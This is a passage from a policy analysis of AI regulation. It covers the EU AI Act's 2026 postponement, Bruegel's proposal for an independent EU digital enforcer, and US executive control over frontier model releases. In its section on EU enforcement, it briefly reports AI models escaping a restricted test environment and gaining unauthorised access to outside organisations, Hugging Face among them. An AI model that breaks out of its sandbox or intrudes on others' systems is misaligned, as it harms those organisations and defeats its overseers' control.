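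Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that a rule that helps when the risk is moderate can do harm when the risk is low. Officials often cannot tell how large the risk is until a technology is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control. They propose letting developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement and punishing only those who sign and break it. In their model this improves the outcome at every level of risk, partly because developers who are willing to be careful will do so only if their competitor also signs. But developers who refuse to sign face no penalty, and they may pose the greatest risk to the public.

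The objection is convincing against rules that fix technical details for many years. It is weaker against an insulated body, which can revise its rules as it learns. A central bank, for example, often changes interest rates without changing its inflation target. The commitment prevents ministers from making changes because an election is near or a company has complained. But without an equivalent target, outsiders may not be able to tell whether an AI regulator changed a rule because it learned something or because it gave in to pressure. Economists have studied how free politicians should be to override such a body, but their answers depend on being able to recognise the circumstances that justify an override.

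Keeping options open can require stricter rules. Nobody can recall a model once people can download it, so uncertainty is a reason to make rules easy to correct but to be slow to permit such releases.

Some parts of an AI safety law also depend much less than others on uncertain science. A legislature can reasonably fix the deadline for developers to report serious incidents, but it has much less basis for fixing the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

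## The European Union's delay of its AI Act, 2025–2026

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years. On 27 July 2026, a new law postponed a large group of those duties six days before they were due to begin. This resembles the deadline example in the previous section, in which a government puts off enforcement because firms are not ready. However, most of the postponed duties concern more ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software, and the EU kept its deadlines for developers of frontier models.

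### The calls to stop the clock

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone software, such as programs that sort job applications, mark exams or assess borrowers. Others are safety components of products such as toys and medical devices. Providers of both must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, including frontier models. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the general-purpose duties in August 2025. The high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for those in products.

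By mid-2025 some governments and many companies wanted more time. According to Out-Law News, the Polish government had drafted proposals that included a possible "stop the clock" law, which would postpone duties that legislators had already adopted. The EU had just used such a law for its rules on corporate sustainability. In June the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said it was open to pausing the AI Act if the tools for complying with it were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

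In early July the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, the French AI developer Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The EU AI Champions Initiative published their letter. Google's owner Alphabet and Facebook's owner Meta also pressed for a delay, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*.

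The Commission publicly refused a delay on 4 July 2025, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", because the deadlines were part of the law. But the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) also gives reasons to doubt that refusal. Regnier mentioned a simplification law due later that year. A reporter then pointed out that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told Politico that week that the Commission would decide on a pause the following month, and that companies should have a year to comply once technical standards were ready. Regnier did not contradict her.

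Five days later, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). In September a Commission official told the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). The official's statement was accurate, since the Commission later proposed postponing only part of the Act. But a company that had relied on Regnier's statement would have planned for the wrong date.

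### From movable dates to fixed ones

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act as part of a wider simplification of EU digital rules. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), describes the proposed timetable. Duties on stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and duties on products 12 months after. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

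Companies would therefore have known the latest possible date but not the actual one, which CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* calls a "moving target". The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected the idea and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The table gives the main dates, mostly from a summary by the law firm Cooley.

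| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national site for supervised testing (a "regulatory sandbox") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
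| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the general-purpose duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For some systems the delay will be permanent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it later. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool first sold in early 2027 could therefore escape the requirements for as long as its design stays much the same, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to meet them from the start. Since AI products change often, many of these exemptions may not last long.

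### What the Omnibus left alone and what it added

The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines and market restrictions (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). From the same day, new chatbots and image generators had to meet the Act's transparency rules.

In September 2026, after security incidents involving AI agents developed by OpenAI, Regnier said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By then the Commission had its full powers over general-purpose models, but the main requirements for hiring software and credit scoring were still more than a year from taking effect.

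Legislators also tightened the Act. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission's AI Office became the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Other changes were more lenient. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. They object that workers' protection is uncertain until the new safeguards arrive, because manufacturers can choose whether to follow the Act's standards. Legislators also narrowed the definition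 of a safety component and weakened the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI.

The Act requires companies to register a system in a public database even if they decide for themselves that it is not high-risk, as long as it is used in a high-risk field. The Commission proposed removing this requirement, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form.

### Why the dates moved

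In the regulation's preamble, the Parliament and the Council attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and product checks. The standards translate a broad legal requirement, such as robustness, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. At the July 2025 briefing, the reporter said the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026, just as the stand-alone duties were due to begin. Many member states had also missed an August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents companies that assess products, said these companies could not get official approval for the work until the authorities were named (quoted in Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*).

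The late standards are good evidence that the August 2026 date had become impractical, but they do not explain the other concessions, such as weakening the duty to train staff.

A second explanation is competitiveness. In a 2024 report for the Commission, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi argued that excessive regulation was holding back European companies. In February 2025 the Commission made cutting red tape an official objective, and it then proposed around a dozen simplification laws on subjects from chemicals to defence. The delay to the AI Act was therefore part of a much broader campaign.

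The expected savings were modest. The Commission estimated that changing the high-risk timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The change to staff training would save about €223 million a year. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were "technical in nature", so it never formally weighed these savings against the harm the rules might have prevented during the delay. An assessment would have taken time and might have slowed the change, as the custom of publishing white papers slowed British governments.

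Critics put more weight on lobbying. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Meta alone spent more than €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. These sums cover all EU digital policy, not just the AI Act.

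The two campaign groups compared the Commission's proposals with what companies had asked for. DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest technology companies, wanted the high-risk duties delayed until at least 12 months after the standards were published. Meta wanted the whole Act paused. After the Commission published its proposal, the trade association CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which are the dates in the final law.

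That match is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because CCIA had taken the dates from the Commission's proposal. Small businesses also wanted the duties to wait for the standards, as did the European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body that includes trade unions as well as employers. Companies were less successful where they lacked such allies. They did not get a pause for general-purpose models, and DigitalEurope failed to get the registration requirement abolished, which consumer groups and data protection authorities had defended. Lobbying seems to have worked best where it coincided with a real practical problem.

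The fourth explanation is American pressure. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the Trump administration backed a year-long campaign to delay the Act. The outcome only partly fits this explanation. American companies that sell high-risk systems gain from the delay, but most of the leading developers of general-purpose models are also American, and their duties started on time. Those would have been the obvious duties to postpone if Washington's wishes had been decisive. American trade threats may have more influence on how strictly the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models.

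Condition 3 requires the pressure to come mainly from voters, and none of these pressures did. The next European elections were not due until 2029, and Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. The 2024 elections mattered indirectly because they strengthened far-right parties, which quickly supported the Omnibus, while Social Democrats called it unacceptable. Meta met far-right members of the Parliament 38 times between those elections and January 2026, compared with once in the whole previous term.

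### Relaxation or repair

Industry groups generally welcomed the proposal as a fix but asked for further changes. Telecoms companies called it "a positive first step" and wanted a full year between the publication of the standards and the duties taking effect. CCIA regretted that the Commission had not raised the amount of computing power above which a model counts as a "systemic risk". Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the whole simplification drive, and a common complaint was that the EU is bad at removing rules (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

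Consumer and digital-rights groups saw the changes as a relaxation of the rules. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the Commission's plans "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowledge. More than 130 civil society groups and trade unions described the wider digital package as the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. This criticism continued after the May deal, which Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, described on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org as a loosening of companies' obligations.

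Academic critics disagree about what was wrong with the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU had only gained time. Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, whom Niestadt cites, argue that the Act's requirements are guardrails and could encourage innovation by increasing public trust. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes reflect a debate about how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

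The new dates for high-risk systems seem mostly to fix a flaw in the original schedule, which would have given companies little or no time to apply the standards before August 2026. The weaker training duty and the gap in the rules for machinery loosen the Act. The exemption for systems that reach the market during the extra 16 months also loosens it, although as a side effect of the delay.

### Did the expectation of a delay help to cause it?

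Like the firms in the previous section's readiness game, companies had good reason to expect a delay by the summer of 2025. The EU had already postponed its sustainability rules, and the Commission had said in June that it might do the same for AI. Virkkunen had also promised companies a year to comply once the standards were ready, which was incompatible with an August 2026 deadline if the standards would not be ready until that summer.

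There is little evidence, however, that companies prepared less as a result. Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing their preparations before and after these signals. Even a company that fully believed in the deadline would have lacked the standards, and in the game a binding date makes matters worse in that case. After the Omnibus, Cooley advised clients "do not stand down on compliance planning", which suggests that lawyers thought some might be tempted to.

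The standards bodies are harder to judge. Their work was running late before the Commission proposed any delay, and turning a new law into technical tests is difficult. But companies help to write European standards, and a company that expects late standards to bring a delay has no reason to hurry. The Commission's proposal would have made this worse by postponing the stand-alone duties by another month for each month that the standards slipped, up to June 2027. The Parliament and the Council removed that incentive by insisting on fixed dates, which the largest technology lobby also wanted.

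The behaviour of national governments fits the game best. They could name supervisory authorities without waiting for technical standards, yet many missed the deadline. Their lateness became one of the official reasons for the delay, which the same governments approved in the Council. It is unclear whether they were late because they expected a delay or because their administrations were slow.

The EU's legislative process also gave companies little reason to trust the original date. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, while industry groups said companies needed about 12 months to prepare. A company aiming for August 2026 would therefore have had to start work while the law could still change before the deadline. Persson and Tabellini's argument about wage contracts implies that the law needs to take longer to change than companies take to prepare.

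It is too early to tell whether companies believe the new dates will hold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from 2 December 2027. That is a sign of real preparation. But the Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all EU digital laws, which could lead to further changes. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to repeat the argument for delay that succeeded in 2025.

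### What an independent enforcer could have done

An independent enforcer could not have stopped the delay, because the dates were in the Act and the Parliament and the Council changed them by passing another law. Even an agency completely protected from ministers would have had to apply the new dates.

A body with enough staff and the power to issue technical specifications might have made the delay less necessary. The Act allows the Commission to issue its own specifications when standards are late, and such a body could have done so in 2025. It could also have reported publicly which governments had failed to name their authorities. Both tasks depend more on expertise and resources than on insulation from politics.

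Whether the EU will reopen the duties on general-purpose models matters more for frontier AI. No EU institution appears to have proposed loosening them between July and late November 2026, and most of the public pressure was for stricter enforcement. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about this and other incidents. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the frontier rules in full.

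Some members of Parliament had also proposed adding rules on liability for harm caused by AI. But according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

The Commission could grant at least one of the industry's requests without a new law. CCIA wants to raise the threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk and so must meet the strictest duties. The Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

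## The proposal for an independent EU digital enforcement authority

The AI Act's duties on developers of frontier models survived its 2026 revision, so their effect depends on how the European Commission enforces them. The Commission also negotiates trade deals with the United States, where most of those developers are based. In a March 2026 policy brief, Bruegel asks whether the Commission should hand its enforcement of three digital laws, including the AI Act, to an agency that has no part in those negotiations.

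### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is a department of the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability or order a recall. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's owner Alphabet that would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

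*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedures. Inspectors can ask for a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the inspectors are testing. In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

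All these powers legally belong to the Commission, which is led by commissioners whom national governments nominate. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" open proceedings, so it can also decide not to. A panel of 60 independent scientists can warn the AI Office about systemic risks, but it only advises. The AI Office therefore has no legal insulation from the commissioners.

The AI Office is also short of specialists. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July the Commission announced another 38. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in 2025 the office was advertising salaries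 of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top companies could earn millions. The office can also hire only EU citizens.

The AI Office's new authority over systems that companies build on their own models does not cover systems used by the police, border authorities and courts, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

While negotiating the 2026 revision, national governments also tried to limit the AI Office's powers over the systems it would supervise. An early Council draft would have required the office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but the next draft, in February 2026, only allowed it to. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* adds that companies could have ignored a "simple request" for information, but would have risked a fine for giving distorted data. The same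 draft did strengthen the office by giving its inspectors broad access to company premises, documents and employees.

### How a trade threat works

American governments have often used trade to influence European rules. In 2021 the Commission suspended work on a digital levy after the United States threatened tariffs. In 2024 it dropped a plan to require certified cloud services to be free from foreign legal interference, after a threat to exclude European companies from American public contracts. In November 2025 American officials openly demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs.

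Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why such threats can work. Suppose the EU gains 3 by enforcing a rule against an American company, and the United States loses 2. A trade war would then reduce the EU's payoff by 5 and the United States' payoff by 1.

| | The US imposes tariffs | The US does not |
|---|---|---|
| The EU enforces | EU −2, US −3 | EU 3, US −2 |
| The EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −1 | EU 0, US 0 |

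If each side chooses its best action, the EU enforces, because enforcing makes it 3 better off whatever the United States does. The United States does not impose tariffs, because they would always cost it 1. The EU therefore gets 3 and the United States gets −2.

Now suppose the United States convinces the Commission that it will retaliate against any enforcement, even though retaliating hurts its own economy. The Commission then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it does not, so it does not enforce. The threat lets the United States avoid a loss of 2 without imposing any tariffs.

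Finally, suppose the decision belongs to an agency that considers only whether a company has broken the law. The agency will enforce regardless of tariffs, so tariffs can only lower the American result from −2 to −3. If the United States accepts this, it will not retaliate, and the EU will get its 3. Bruegel's earlier article *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) compares this to burning a bridge so that retreat is impossible.

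This is a commitment problem. The EU would like to promise in advance that it will enforce, but once it faces a believable threat, it does better by giving way. Condition 2 also holds, because the United States makes the threat only if it expects the Commission to yield. But condition 3 fails, because European voters play no part in the game. The enforcer needs protection from the people responsible for trade policy, which it could have while still answering to an elected parliament.

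### If the tariffs come anyway

If the United States has also committed itself to retaliating, the agency enforces the rules, the US imposes tariffs, and the EU ends up with −2 instead of the 0 it would have got by giving way. On these numbers, creating the agency is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 60%. That threshold falls as the harm from a trade war grows relative to the benefit of enforcement.

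Bruegel expects retaliation to become hard to sustain once it achieves nothing. Its example is a threat in January 2026 against the United Kingdom, where the independent regulator Ofcom was investigating the social network X. Bruegel calls the threat empty because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations, but this was a prediction, since the brief appeared only two months after the threat. Bruegel also notes that the Trump administration had already imposed car tariffs that harmed American manufacturers. A Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 made some tariffs harder to impose without Congress, but the president could still retaliate against foreign measures considered discriminatory.

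The United States could also put pressure on the people who write the rules. The digital levy and the cloud requirements were proposals for new rules, so an independent enforcer could not have saved either. If tariffs no longer influenced individual cases, Washington might demand that the EU weaken the law itself or abolish the agency. The agency's security would then depend on condition 5.

A more basic objection is that the agency may be wrong to ignore trade. In the example, a trade war harms Europeans more than enforcement benefits them, and they might reasonably want someone they can vote out to weigh the two. The best reply is that giving in to one threat invites more, so the EU may lose much more than a single case. But an agency that refuses to consider trade cannot make that judgement either, so politicians would have to make it when they created the agency.

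It is unclear how often the Commission gives way to pressure in enforcement. In March 2026, Bruegel had no evidence that the Commission had misapplied any of the three laws, but noted that a failure to investigate is hard to prove. In July the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, and President Trump then threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. The fine shows that the Commission can act against a large American company despite the risk of retaliation.

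Bruegel also worries about excessive enforcement, because a Commission that wants Europe to depend less on American technology might punish foreign companies unfairly. The phrase "protect European" appeared in Commission documents on digital policy about four times a year from 2000 to 2019, and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. The count is not evidence about any particular case, but it illustrates why American companies might also prefer an enforcer with no industrial policy to pursue.

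### Do independent agencies enforce better?

Bruegel's evidence comes mostly from competition authorities, which investigate individual companies much as the AI Office does. Bruegel also cites Gilardi's 2002 study of why governments grant independence.

Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence ranked higher for the perceived quality of their work. Larger agencies also did better. However, perceived quality partly reflects reputation, and countries with good public administration may have agencies that are both independent and well regarded.

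Ma (2010) distinguished independence in practice from independence in law. Independence in practice improved the enforcement of antitrust and merger law, but the effect vanished where an agency was independent only in law and the government kept some political control over it. Guidi (2015) confirmed this in a study of EU competition policy. These findings are compatible with Koop and Hanretty's if independence in law often, but not always, leads to independence in practice.

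A survey by Koop and Jordana (2022) found that studies of utility and financial regulators tended to report either better regulation or no significant effect. Bruegel's conclusion that a digital authority would "greatly improve" enforcement is too confident, given that Bruegel also describes the empirical evidence as limited. But the findings support its emphasis on practical safeguards.

The proposal takes its safeguards from two existing EU agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). Their leaders serve fixed terms, and ESMA's can lose their posts only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. Both agencies charge fees to the firms they supervise, which protects their budgets from political control. Companies can challenge the agencies' decisions before the EU's Court of Justice.

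### Why the AI Act would have to wait

Bruegel's September 2025 article recommended an independent authority for digital enforcement in general. The March 2026 brief recommended an agency only for the Digital Services Act, which governs illegal content and other risks on online platforms.

The Digital Services Act faces the greatest political pressure because it affects freedom of speech. The US House Judiciary Committee called it a foreign censorship threat in a report, and Poland's president vetoed the national law implementing it. Its obligations are also unlikely to change soon, and the Commission has issued guidelines that narrow the enforcer's discretion. By contrast, enforcement of the Digital Markets Act depends heavily on the Commission's competition law work, so separating the two could duplicate work and make investigations harder to coordinate.

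For the AI Act, Bruegel's main objection is that the law is still changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission then proposed amending the Act before all of it applied. The AI Office helps draft these changes, and Bruegel fears that the Commission would write worse laws if its experts moved to a separate agency.

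Bruegel's argument about expertise conflicts with the need for commitment. Keeping the experts inside the Commission may improve the next version of the law while leaving enforcement of the current one open to trade pressure. Bruegel's preference is reasonable while the AI Office has only a few dozen safety specialists, because splitting them between two bodies could leave both too weak. It is less convincing if the law keeps changing for many years, because a political body would still be enforcing the rules on frontier developers during that time.

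Another difficulty is the EU's Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 court ruling, which bars the Commission from giving an outside agency broad discretion over policy. The Court of Justice relaxed the doctrine in a 2014 case about ESMA's power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). It allowed some discretion if the law sets objective criteria and courts can review the decisions. Legislators relied on this ruling when they created AMLA in 2024 and gave it the power to fine financial firms.

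Bruegel sees less legal risk for the AI Act than for the Digital Markets Act, because much of the AI Act resembles product safety law. An agency can check whether a company has supplied the required documents without making policy. But frontier developers must also reduce systemic risks, and Bruegel accepts that judging whether they have done enough may involve discretion. The legal limit on agency discretion is therefore hardest to satisfy for the decisions that matter most to AI safety, unless legislators can define adequate protection more precisely.

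The AI Act requires the Commission to consider by 2029 whether the EU needs an agency. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority is expected to take about four years from its creation to become fully operational. On that timetable, an agency that legislators approved in 2029 would be fully operational around 2033.

### Ireland's AI office

National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems outside the AI Office's remit. FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee asked in June 2026 for a stand-alone AI office outside the Department of Enterprise, with its own budget and enough technical expertise. The government had promised an independent statutory body in February, but in May the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission warned another parliamentary committee that the planned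 system of oversight was not independent enough and had too few resources (IHREC, 2026).

A law signed on 21 July created the AI Office of Ireland as an independent statutory body. Its main job is to coordinate existing regulators, which keep the power to investigate and fine companies in their own sectors. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) also lists driving "AI innovation and adoption" among the office's tasks. The office has no authority over frontier models, which remain the Commission's responsibility.

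### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The security incidents of July 2026 were the Commission's first serious test. Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers.

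By early September the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to selected developers, without naming them. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent them formal requests. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control.

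On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings.

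One reason for caution is that an independent agency would face the same legal uncertainty about whether the two incidents violated the AI Act. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Four months is also not especially slow for the Commission. It opened a case against X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but did not find an infringement until December 2025. Its handling of the AI incidents so far looks like ordinary enforcement, and none of these reports attributes the pace to American pressure.

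A decision not to proceed would be harder to interpret, because outsiders might not know whether the Commission had accepted the research exemption or wanted to avoid tariffs. If an agency with no role in trade made the decision, tariffs would be a less likely explanation. The EU could also require the Commission to open a case whenever it has a reasonable suspicion, or to publish its reasons for declining. That would need no new agency, but the Council's February draft removed a similar duty for AI systems.

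## United States federal AI policy and the end of protected commissioners

The United States has had independent regulators for well over a century, but Congress has never put one in charge of frontier AI. Federal safety policy has depended mostly on executive orders, which presidents can issue and revoke on their own.

### Repealing the 2023 order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of frontier models to share the results of their safety tests with the federal government. Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). The order had imposed fairly light duties. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, counts only two main categories of regulation in it, covering AI and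 cloud companies.

Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, so its repeal reflected a change of aims rather than the temptation in the flood-plain example. The pressure did come through an election, as condition 3 requires. If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, an insulated body might have kept it in force, but this would have gone against the winning candidate's declared policy.

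The Biden administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to test advanced models. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that industry sources told the New York Times the government had "sidelined" it. The center still tests models under voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway doubts its independence from the companies because it relies on their consent and describes itself as the industry's main contact in government.

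### Tighter control in 2026

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused certain terms in a contract with the Department of Defense. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign firms. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. A federal court blocked these measures, according to *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026).

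That dispute was about a contract, but safety policy changed soon afterwards. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities and held it back from general release. Trump planned to sign an executive order in response on 21 May, then postponed it. The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release, and the final version cut this to 30 (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

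Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose whether to give the government early access. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

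Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two strongest models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Kahn (2026). In practice, the company had to shut down both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the directive did not explain the security concern in detail. It later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic announced on 1 July that the government had lifted the controls. Fable 5 was to return gradually, while Mythos 5 was at first available only to American organisations.

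At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the announcement with "Bad news". The administration approved a general launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. In early August it reportedly completed the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but did not publish it. Several senators then wrote to the administration to ask for details.

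### Rules that nobody could read

The president abolished a reporting duty and, 17 months later, was deciding when the leading companies could release their models. The commitment argument predicts that governments will loosen safety rules under pressure, but not this later control over releases.

New information accounts for part of the change. Nobody had seen a model with Mythos's abilities in January 2025, and condition 1 lets governments respond to such discoveries. The Center for American Progress, though very critical of the administration, accepts that another government might have acted similarly against Mythos. But Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, thinks the safety concerns were predictable. PYMNTS reports his complaint that the government had hired no experts to prepare for them and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

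Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to its restricted launch becoming the long-term default. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies that created major uncertainty. Supporters of strict regulation made a similar complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls for compulsory standards, but also for penalties that do not depend on "political whims" and a clear procedure for restricting a model.

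The companies' problem resembles that of the power station. Suppose a model costs 100 to train and earns 20 a month for six months, until a rival overtakes it. The developer makes a profit of 20, which a single month offline would wipe out. Strict tests would be easier to plan for if the government published them, because the developer could build the necessary safeguards before launch.

Unpredictable control can still make companies more careful. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced its competitor's models offline, and the Center for American Progress sees that shutdown as an implicit threat to every developer. But the same discretion could be abused. The think tank gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the other. An insulated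 body might prevent such favouritism, which is a reason to want one even if no government is tempted to relax its safety rules.

### Trump v. Slaughter

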